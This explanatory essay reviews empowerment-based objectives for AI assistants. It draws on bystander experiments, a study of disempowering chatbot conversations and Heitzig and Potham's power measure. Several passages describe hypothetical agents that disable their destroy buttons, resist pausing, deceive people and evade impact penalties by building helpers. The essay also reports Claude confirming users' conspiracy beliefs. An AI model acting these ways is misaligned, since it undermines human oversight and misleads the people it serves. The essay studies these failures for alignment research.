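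Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations of 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. They found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, or people were unsure of their preferences or mainly wanted to save effort. After they accounted for these four factors, the overall effect of larger menus was significant. The two analyses differ on whether anyone can predict when a long menu will hurt, but both give an important role to what people already know about their own preferences.

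Kreps's theory of option value assumes that people find out what they want before they choose from the menu, but a shopper facing 24 unfamiliar jams may still not know when it is time to choose. An assistant that keeps many options open therefore needs some idea of whether the person's preferences will be clear by then. The robot in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* would have to estimate how reliably the person chooses and limit the number of options accordingly.

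### When someone else loses

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave others with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that colleagues have nowhere to meet. The paper also reports tests for such losses in simulation.

They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under a trained assistant with what it would be under a reference assistant. In their experiments, the reference assistant acted at random:

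D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over a run, with later steps discounted. If J is 20 bits with the random assistant and 15 with the trained one, D is 5 bits. The bystander counts as disempowered whenever D is above 0, so the rates below measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not by how much.

This measure can detect losses that reachability misses. Suppose an assistant carries a bystander from room to room on its own schedule. The bystander can still end up in every room, but their own actions no longer affect which one.

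The researchers also proved that the bystander must lose under a certain condition. Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If a trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses exceed the bystander's other gains, then D is positive. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't show how often assistants will behave like this, which the experiments address.

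The experiments used 400 randomly generated layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. Boxes and walls blocked some squares. The layout generator put boxes right beside the user, so that the user needed help from the start, and kept the other boxes away from the bystander's route.

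In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and another to help with the user's inferred goal. Neither received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. The table shows how often the bystander was worse off than with the random assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
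|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be chance in the first two rows, but it is too large for that in the last two. Goal inference did worst when the assistant was most capable, while the assistant that maximised empowerment did less harm once it could move any box. The researchers suggest that it then had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often.

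To see how bystanders lost empowerment, the researchers examined runs from the layouts with the largest losses:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and couldn't pull them back. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. This happened when it maximised empowerment but not when it inferred the goal.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.
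- An assistant that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant gained nothing by moving the box. Goal inference produced the greater loss, since an assistant that maximises empowerment also counts the corner as a place the user might go.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so again and again when the bystander tried to move near the user.

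The researchers think that goal inference encouraged freezing because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because it assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's options. If this is right, the low rate of 27% is partly due to that simplification, and an assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might behave differently. The comparison with a random assistant may also have kept the rate low, since a random assistant will sometimes freeze the bystander too.

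The result is still a serious warning about goal inference. According to the paper's appendix, the assistant that helped with the user's goal could observe that goal, so wrong guesses about it don't explain the harm. Perfect knowledge of what one person wants can make an assistant more likely to harm everyone else for that person's benefit. The grids are small and the simulated bystanders never adapt, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office or hospital.

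One possible remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals than when the assistant maximised only the user's empowerment, but the user reached significantly fewer.

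The sum gives both people equal weight, and nothing in the measure shows whether that is right. A nurse's robot should perhaps give more weight to a patient in its way than to a visitor. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises a further worry about whose empowerment to pursue. Someone could change one sign in the objective to train an agent that minimises a person's empowerment, and might use it against political opponents.

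### Help that people like

Another approach is to train the assistant on people's ratings of its help. But Sharma and colleagues found that people can give high ratings to conversations that may leave them less in control of their lives.

These researchers consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They don't measure empowerment in bits. In one imagined case, someone who values a forest asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their position. Conversations rarely reveal enough about a person's values to show whether they were disempowered, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

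Four researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. In a check, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings on a four-step scale from none to severe.

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

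The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Most of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may differ for later models and other companies' chatbots.

In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them when to send them, and users came back for the next one. Some people who had sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018%. The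 true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

For ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or taken on value judgements that were not their own. The method partly explains this low share, because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

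The ratings have other limits. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Higher ratings could also mean that many people want to hand over some decisions. But the results for false beliefs suggest that people can approve of help that misleads them if they don't notice.

Developers often use such ratings to train a *preference model* that predicts which replies people will like, then use it to guide the chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one the model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The model's scores therefore didn't reflect users' apparent liking for such replies,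 but they didn't counteract it either.

An assistant that maximised empowerment instead would make different mistakes. Sharma and colleagues don't consider it disempowering to rely on GPS, even if people lose the ability to navigate by the stars. But if a driver follows every direction, and the state includes the directions on the screen, their choice of turn carries almost no further information about where they will end up, so their effective empowerment is close to zero. The same is true of someone who sends every message a chatbot writes for them. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have a reason to withhold both kinds of help, while one that maximised approval might provide both. Most drivers are happy to follow directions, but some of the people who sent the chatbot's messages wished they had written their own. To help both groups, an assistant has to know which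 decisions a person wants to make for themselves.

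## Measuring people's power by the goals they can reach

Empowerment counts any outcome a person could control, whether or not anyone would want it, and it assumes that people never choose badly. In the most developed attempt to correct both faults, Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals they could attain, given how people really behave. The idea comes from Sen's capability approach, which proposes measuring what people can do and be. A first version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, came out in August 2025, and a fuller one with more proofs followed a year later.

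The robot starts with a list of goals that people might have, each defined as the set of states that would satisfy it, and a model of how a person would act on each goal. It doesn't try to find out which of these goals a person has.

### From goals to bits

The first step is to work out how well a person could attain goal g from state s:

C(s, g) = E[γᴺ]

This is the formula for reachability, except that it uses the model of what the person would do, including mistakes, instead of the best possible policy. N is again the number of steps. Suppose someone can get through a door in two steps but breaks the key in the lock one time in five. With γ = 0.9, C is 0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65.

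This formula satisfies six axioms. They require, for example, that C is 0 only when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and that C otherwise depends on its value in the states that may come next. Many other formulas also satisfy the axioms. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest and called this a pragmatic choice.

The second step adds up the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, ignoring delay. The exponent ζ applied to each goal's probability of success is greater than 1, so unreliable goals count for less. With the suggested value, ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. Four goals that can each be attained half the time give 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits.

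Here the axioms do more of the work:

- All goals count alike, goals out of reach count for nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions require a sum over goals.
- Making an easier goal more attainable, at the equal expense of a harder one, increases power. Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. These conditions require an exponent above 1.
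- Power in two unrelated parts of life adds up, which requires the logarithm.

The measure corrects two of the errors described earlier. If the list contains only a person's four real goals, a board of useless switches adds nothing, and the robot prefers real help. If a robot swaps the controls for two goals, the person's power drops sharply, because they now attain neither. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that someone who could attain either of two separate goals 90% of the time must have at least 0.53 bits of empowerment, but that no amount of empowerment guarantees that a person can attain any goal.

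### Adding up people and moments

The robot then combines the power of everyone it affects:

P(s) = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ(s))

Each person h adds a loss to the sum, and with ξ = 1, that loss halves with every extra bit of power. Two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 1 bit and the other 3, P is only 0.68. The plain sum of empowerment tried in the study of bystanders would be the same in both cases. This form of P follows from axioms under which everyone counts alike, people with unlimited power have no effect on P, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is a gain. A robot dividing money between two people would usually split it equally, unless power grew very steeply with wealth.

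The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. Suppose two people each have 1 bit, meaning a choice between two goals. With ξ = 1, no gain to the second person could make up for taking away the first person's choice. But the protection weakens as the number of people grows. With two others, the robot could remove one person's last choice if it raised each of the others from two goals to more than four. In general, one person's loss outweighs any gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others, so protecting that person against gains to a million others requires a ξ of about 20. At that value, the score depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

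The score also depends on how many people there are, because everyone whose power is finite adds to the loss. With ξ = 1, one person with 1 bit gives P = 1, while two such people give P = 0. If the dead drop out of the sum, a death can raise the score. Keeping them in the sum at 0 bits prevents this, but someone must then decide when people who don't yet exist should enter it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise, along with the question of who counts as human.

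The next formula covers the future:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σₜ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−η·P(sₜ)))^ρ]

Here γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor and t counts steps from now. The axioms for time and for uncertainty each allow three kinds of formula. Heitzig and Potham chose the kind that favours steady power over power that rises and falls, and predictable power over a gamble. Every moment adds a loss, just as every person does, so a history that stops early can score better than one that continues. They avoid this in their own examples by making the last state repeat forever, and other designers would need to do the same.

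Finally, the robot chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

(E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−βᵣ),

where s′ is the state that follows. This is *soft maximisation*, which favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest. If one action is a bit better than another and βᵣ is 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to take it. The aim is to limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important about power, which its designers think almost certain. The cost is that the robot sometimes knowingly takes a worse action.

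The axioms do not fix the values of seven parameters: γ, γᵣ, ζ, ξ, η, ρ and βᵣ. Together, they determine how much a distant goal is worth compared with a near one, and how much one person may lose for another's benefit.

### Menus, confirmations and promises

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several simple situations. In one, it decides how many items to offer someone. The person is noisily rational and picks the item they want from a menu of k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β again sets how reliably they choose. A longer menu covers more goals but makes each harder to attain. The best length is about

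(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this gives about six items. Such a person would have 1.09 bits of power with six jams and 0.50 with 24, but their empowerment would be higher with 24. The answer is sensitive to β, falling to two items with β = 1 and rising to 19 with β = 3. The model also treats every wrong item as equally tempting.

In another case, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The robot can require several orders in a row for the same task, and if the person fails to confirm, they start again. With γ = 0.99, the results are:

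| Orders needed | Robot does the right task | C, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for one confirmation. The choice between one and two is close, and the 2025 version, which didn't count the delay of the final, successful round, recommended two. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would not ask at all, because that measure ignores mistakes. But this robot considers stakes only when they affect what people can do. If sending a message to the wrong friend would cause only embarrassment, the robot would check the message no more than it would check a sandwich order.

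The robot also has a reason to make binding promises. The 2025 version describes a robot that can do A or B and a person with two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person can reach one goal and has 0 bits of power. If the buttons work but have no labels, the person has to guess, so each goal succeeds half the time and their power is −1 bit. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, the person can reach either goal and has 1 bit. The robot therefore learns to follow instructions without guessing which one it will get. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that a robot that can commit to any plan does best to commit to the one it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan around it.

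The one published experiment is small. In the 2025 version, a simulated person stands behind a locked door on a grid, and every open square is a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows a program can learn from the measure, but not that the measure is better than empowerment, which also did well on a similar grid. A companion paper on larger problems, promised in August 2026, does not seem to have appeared by early December.

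### Options the robot would withhold

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. In one example, a robot can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, since they can choose whether to use it. But the person loses the robot's help for a time if they pause it, and for good if they destroy it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button.

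Their proof states power in bits but then calculates as if the figures were numbers of goals, so its exact thresholds are unreliable. The conclusion survives a calculation in bits. Let p be the chance at each step that the person has the robot paused, and d the number of bits its help adds. With ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and the destroy button off, the robot leaves the pause button on only if

p < 1/(γᵣ(2^d − 1)).

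With a discount factor of γᵣ = 0.99, a robot that adds 3 bits accepts being paused about one step in seven, and a robot that adds 10 bits about one in 1,000. The more useful the robot is, the less it allows people to interrupt it. At the same discount factor, a robot disables its destroy button if there is a 1% chance at each step that the person will press it, however little the robot helps.

The 2025 version finds the same pattern with a pill that puts someone in a permanent coma. If the person could otherwise attain about 100 goals, the robot hands over the pill only when the chance that they take it is below one in a million per step. In both cases the robot grants an irreversible option only to someone who will almost certainly never use it. This prevents accidents, but it also disables the button for people who have good reason to destroy a robot.

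The robot may also mislead people about each other. In an example from the 2025 version, two people each choose whether to yield or insist. If only one yields, that person attains their goal a third of the time and the one who insists always does. If both yield, each succeeds three quarters of the time, and if both insist, a sixth of the time. Yielding is the better reply to someone who insists, so the robot can get both to yield by making each believe that the other will insist. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the losses then total 3.6, compared with 10 if one person correctly expects the other to yield and so insists. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts.

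A robot can also gain more power than it gives. For example, it might open a series of boxes full of switches, a few with labels people can read and more with labels only the robot can read. It gives the person the switches with labels people can read, because they add to the person's power. It keeps the others, because handing them over would only delay opening the next box, and it will use them if it needs them to reach that box. If some of the switches it keeps could destroy the world, soft maximisation leaves a small chance that it flips one of those.

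Dependence on the robot is a related problem. The measure counts what people can do with the robot's help, so someone who could do nothing alone may still score highly. To discourage such dependence, Heitzig and Potham would have the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people.

They are not sure that the robot's refusals and deceptions are undesirable, because the robot refuses or deceives people only when doing so raises their total power. But this defence works only if the measure captures what matters about power, and someone who has been deceived may reasonably object even if they are now more likely to get what they want.

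### What the robot still has to know

The robot never forms a belief about what anyone currently wants, and in this sense it is goal-agnostic. But its scores depend on the list of possible goals. The axioms require only that every state satisfies at least one goal on the list, so many different lists would qualify.

Two lists of goals can both satisfy the axioms but lead the robot to different choices in the earlier example, where it either opens the door to room B for someone in room A or gives them the lamp with 1,024 settings. If the list contains two goals, being in A and being in B, opening the door adds about 1 bit and the lamp adds nothing, so the robot opens the door. If the list contains a separate goal for every combination of room and setting, the lamp adds about 10 bits for someone who makes no mistakes, so the robot chooses the lamp.

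Heitzig and Potham admit that the list of goals can distort the result when some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. Alternatively, they suggest making every state a goal, which removes the need to write a list, but the lamp then counts for 10 bits again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, add that a robot maximising the measure could manipulate the choice of goals, and promise a separate paper on this problem and a possible fix.

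A better source for the list might be a language model, which has learned from human writing what people tend to want. Heitzig and Potham hope to use such models so that the robot needs no data about any individual. The resulting list would probably include rooms but not lamp settings, because people care about rooms. The robot would therefore still rely on knowledge of what people want, though not of what a particular person wants today.

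With a reasonable list of goals, the measure can do better than the four compared earlier. Suppose the person in the house with four doors has a hurt knee, so every walk takes five steps, while naming a place and being carried there by the robot takes two. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, opening all the doors gives the person 0.48 bits and offering to carry them wherever they say gives 1.39, so the robot makes the offer, which is nearly the best help available. Without the injury, each walk takes one step and opening the doors gives 1.70 bits, so the robot opens the cellar again. It would do the same whether the person was 50% or 99% likely to want the desk, because the axioms give every goal equal weight.

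The robot also needs to know how people would act on each goal, including goals they don't have. It can't learn this just by watching them, because different combinations of goals and errors can produce the same behaviour. Mistakes about this make the robot less helpful. For example, if it assumes that β is 3 when it is 2, it offers 19 items instead of six, and the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 60% to 29%.

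Some of the model's assumptions also serve a purpose other than accuracy. To encourage commitments, the 2025 version assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. The robot also calculates people's power from its own model, so if that model overrates their abilities, the robot's actions look more helpful than they are. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce this kind of "wishful thinking", and call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

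## What happens when capable agents optimise these measures

Researchers have tested option measures on small grids, in video games and in code completion with modest language models. No published work seems to describe a frontier system trained mainly on such a measure. Today's agents are far more capable than the ones in these tests. The evaluator METR has found that the length of software tasks agents can complete is growing rapidly, and agents now finish some tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. How well the measures work in capable agents is therefore a question about present systems, but the answers so far come mostly from theory.

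In the experiments with bystanders, the assistant that maximised its user's empowerment did less harm once it could move any box, so a more capable assistant isn't always more harmful. But a stronger agent is better at finding whatever scores highest, including things its designers never thought of. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the different ways a stand-in for a goal can fail tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. If the system's own optimisation works against the goal, this may not show until that optimisation is powerful. Good results on a small grid are therefore weak evidence of how a stronger agent would behave.

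### What the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied agents whose objective covers only part of what a person values. Their argument has three main premises:

1. The objective leaves out at least one feature of the world that the person values.
2. Features compete for limited resources, so giving up a little of one always makes room for a little more of another.
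3. The agent keeps pushing its objective towards the highest possible value.

They prove that if the world then settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could still give up some of it to gain more of something its objective counts.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of these four scores. No score can fall below 0, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. If revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at 6, the total is 16. The total can rise to 20 on the way, when all four scores are 5, but the system keeps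 optimising until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0, for a total of 14.1.

A second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. Then, for any level of value, however low, the agent ends up at or below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

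Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that this last condition may not hold. In the example, a system that started with a total of 10 would still gain by ending at 14.1. The second theorem also doesn't apply if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a more plausible condition, that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under that condition, an agent that fully optimises its objective will eventually make things worse than they are today.

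Empowerment doesn't measure pain, effort, privacy or whether people want the outcomes they control. The best reply is that people can use options, unlike ad revenue, to get the things the measure leaves out. Cannell similarly argued that empowerment should remain a good objective under strong optimisation, because plans for nearly all long-term goals involve gaining it. This works for anything the person can still choose, such as rest or company, but not for losses that no later choice can repair. An irreversible treatment that gave someone two more active hours a day and a permanent headache could raise their empowerment, and a more capable assistant would find more trades like this.

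Including every feature is not enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider objectives that rise with everything people value but weight those things differently from how people do. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant might be rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but with so much weight on meals that it gives up satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues prove that for every outcome on the efficient frontier, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse, some objective of this kind leads to that outcome. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same problem even with a good list of goals, because it weights all goals equally and a person might not.

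Testing the objective in advance may not catch the error. Cross and colleagues describe a system that controls two railway switches, which allow four combinations. Its values match people's for three of them, but it rates the fourth, which causes a crash, highest. With 20 switches there are about a million combinations, and the system could still aim for the only one it values wrongly. These results show that disastrous objectives can pass a demanding test. They don't show how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

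### Optimising less hard

If the harm comes from optimising a flawed measure too strongly, an agent could optimise it less strongly. Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation does this, but it protects better against small errors than large ones. With βᵣ = 5, if a harmful action scores 10 bits higher than a good one, their robot is about 10^15 times as likely to take the harmful one.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantiliser*, an agent that limits the harm however wrong its measure is. The designer supplies a distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by its measure and picks at random from the top tenth. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent drew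 from that distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching as hard as possible might turn up only bad apples.

If one ordinary action in 1,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of actions has at most a 1% chance of disaster per choice. Over 100 separate choices, that chance could reach 63%, compared with about 10% for someone who acts as people usually do. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the distribution of actions they draw from. A distribution of what people ordinarily do also contains a lot of information about what they want, since people avoid most of the actions they would hate.

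An agent that only has to score well could build another agent that maximises the score. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will rarely do this if it is very unlikely in the distribution of actions the quantiliser samples from. That condition was easier to assume in 2015. Many people now hand work to AI agents, so a distribution based on their behaviour would include delegating to them.

Weaker optimisation also makes an agent less useful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind don't expect the added safety to justify this loss, because weaker optimisation restricts all of the agent's planning and execution. They are more positive about training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, which gives the agent no reason to develop elaborate plans. Such training fits badly with option measures, because people often benefit from an option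 long after they get it. An overseer could approve steps that will bring benefits later, but would have to judge which options are worth having.

People could also let the agent run and stop it when things start to get worse. Neth considers this promising but notes that harm can be delayed, that its cause may be unclear, and that the agent must let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham's robot would usually disable the button that destroys it.

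### Penalties and helpers

Another answer to the theorem is to give the agent a task and use the measure as a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot could hold every omitted feature at its present level, any gain in a suitably chosen objective would be a real gain. If people also kept changing which features the robot could trade against each other, the robot would eventually reach the best possible state. But as Neth objects, people would need to know how much each feature matters in every state, which an incomplete objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

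Nobody can list all the omitted features, so reachability and AUP instead measure what the agent could still do. Stuart Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can get around these measures by keeping its own measured abilities constant while a second agent it has built acts for it.

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot's goal is to press a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily it could achieve an auxiliary goal, getting a red button pressed. Suppose the red button is eight steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, so the auxiliary goal is worth 0.43. If the shortest route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, the value rises to 0.9 on the way, and the robot is penalised for the gain. But the robot can build a helper and send it along that route instead. The value then stays at 0.43 and there is no penalty, because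 the robot is still eight steps from the red button.

This works only if the robot can't command the helper. If it could order the helper to press the red button, that would be its quickest way to get the button pressed, and the value would rise. So the robot has to give up some control over what it builds, which does little to make the result safer.

How free the helper is depends on the baseline:

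- With the *stepwise inaction baseline* and no simulation, the robot can program the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever it likes. Building the helper doesn't change the robot's abilities on the next turn, and afterwards the robot does nothing, which never carries a penalty.
- If the penalty comes from *simulations of inaction*, as in the full version of AUP, the helper is less free. The robot does nothing in the simulations and also does nothing in reality, so the helper can't behave well in one and badly in the other.
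- With the *inaction baseline*, the robot can get round a penalty on gains, as in the example above. A penalty on losses holds up better. If the robot gives the helper its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button, so it has to keep the helper obedient.

When the penalty covers both gains and losses, the robot needs a helper that obeys it in a limited way. For example, the helper might agree to press the red button on request, but only after a delay that keeps the auxiliary goal at its original value. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but always carries a bank card. In the most extreme version, the helper encloses the robot, promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise, and can then gather power freely.

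Even without a helper, the robot can make itself unable to turn while walking, so that it passes beside the red button without ever being able to step onto it. Any penalty on what an agent could do gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions in convenient ways.

Banning helpers would require defining them, and Armstrong points out that even a rolling boulder could be one. Penalising only losses closes most of the loophole but, as Naiff and Goel note, doesn't stop the agent from gaining power. A third repair is to measure the world instead of the agent's abilities. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal to track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and keep them close to what they would have been without the agent. A helper's effects would then count too. But someone has to choose facts that change only when something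 important happens.

Turner proposed using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve it. A helper that will do the task makes success more likely, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent builds one. But the penalty also discourages the agent from getting better at its task in harmless ways.

Turner has not presented AUP as a solution for very capable agents. Turner's 2022 thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power, and it puts the probability that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. Turner later warned of a more basic problem, which is that reward functions do not specify an agent's goals. Reward changes what a network learns, but the network may not end up pursuing reward. Even an agent trained with a perfect penalty might therefore not have the goal of limiting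 what the penalty measures.

### Changing the person

Effective empowerment, a measure of how much control someone has, depends on the person as well as their surroundings, so an assistant can raise it by changing the person. Suppose someone could spend each day in any of four places but always chooses the garden. Their choice is completely predictable, so their effective empowerment over where they spend the day is 0 bits. If the assistant persuaded them to pick a place at random, it would rise to 2 bits, but they would spend three days out of four somewhere they like less.

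Ordinary empowerment doesn't depend on habits, but it gives an assistant a reason to alter people's bodies and minds wherever these limit what people can do. Cannell accepted that a capable system would eventually try this. The system might begin with persuasion, which takes little effort, and later change people's minds more directly. Cannell thought such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest.

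One critic imagined a machine that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts whatever the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would make an enormous difference, so the person's empowerment would be extremely high, but they couldn't steer the universe towards anything they wanted.

The assistant must also identify the person and their actions in its own model of the world. If it counts every command from a user's account as the user's action, a script that sends commands from that account would raise the user's measured control, even while the user sleeps. The definition of a person can also be too broad. If a system adds up the empowerment of everything it counts as an agent, including simple programs, the easiest way to raise the total may be to run more programs.

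Designers could train the world model only to make accurate predictions, so that the system gains nothing from errors that inflate the measure. This would help with factual mistakes, but a model can predict every keystroke correctly and still use a bad definition of which keystrokes are the person's. Designers could also measure only what the person could have done before the assistant changed them. That would remove the reward for manipulation, but also the reward for teaching someone to swim, which does give them more options. To tell the two apart, the assistant has to know which changes the person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty when they compared ways to serve people whose goals change.

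### Options that nobody uses

Using one option often means giving up others. Suppose a ticket admits its holder to any one of eight concerts, held on successive nights. If the holder goes on the first night, they have no choice left, so their empowerment falls to 0. If they wait, they still have eight options (seven concerts or none), so their empowerment is 3 bits. Waiting also leaves more options than going on each of the next six nights. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore recommend waiting until the last night, even if the holder most wanted to hear the third concert.

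The ticket is valuable only because someone can use it, but the measure rewards the assistant for leaving it unused. Heitzig and Potham's measure tends to do the same here, because going to one concert makes the other seven goals unreachable.

The best reply is that the person holds the ticket and can ignore the advice. Hoarding does little harm if the assistant only offers options and the person chooses among them. But a capable assistant that manages someone's money and calendar, or is very persuasive, could keep them from using what it has saved. A deadline doesn't solve the problem either, since the assistant in the example recommends waiting even though the ticket expires. Economists would compare what the person might learn by waiting with what they would miss, but to do that the assistant has to know how much they want to hear the third concert.

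### Keeping influence for later

There is still a serious case for keeping options open when the stakes are long-term. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things people like. Jessica Taylor argued for this by imagining the people divided into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

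The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could copy it. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain *flexible influence*, which they can later use for whatever they choose. Assistants could then help people compete without knowing their final values, and people could take their time working those values out.

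The argument needs three things to be true:

- **Influence has to be flexible.** If AI is better at pursuing simple goals, such as profit, than goals that are hard to specify, the simple goals will gain ground even if few people would choose them.
- **People's assistants have to keep up.** An assistant that defers to its user's immediate wishes might lose to a system that defers to nobody. Christiano's answer is that the user's wish can be broad, such as to make money and keep the user in control of it.
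- **People have to remain able to decide.** They need to survive and to keep their judgement, even if other systems try to manipulate them.

The assumption gives a good reason not to let people lose power while they are still unsure what they want. It helps much less with everyday requests, because a person who wants to get through a door today has little use for influence over the distant future. It also only postpones the need to know what people want. They have to supply that knowledge themselves when they use their influence, and until then the assistant has to understand what it means for them to be in control.

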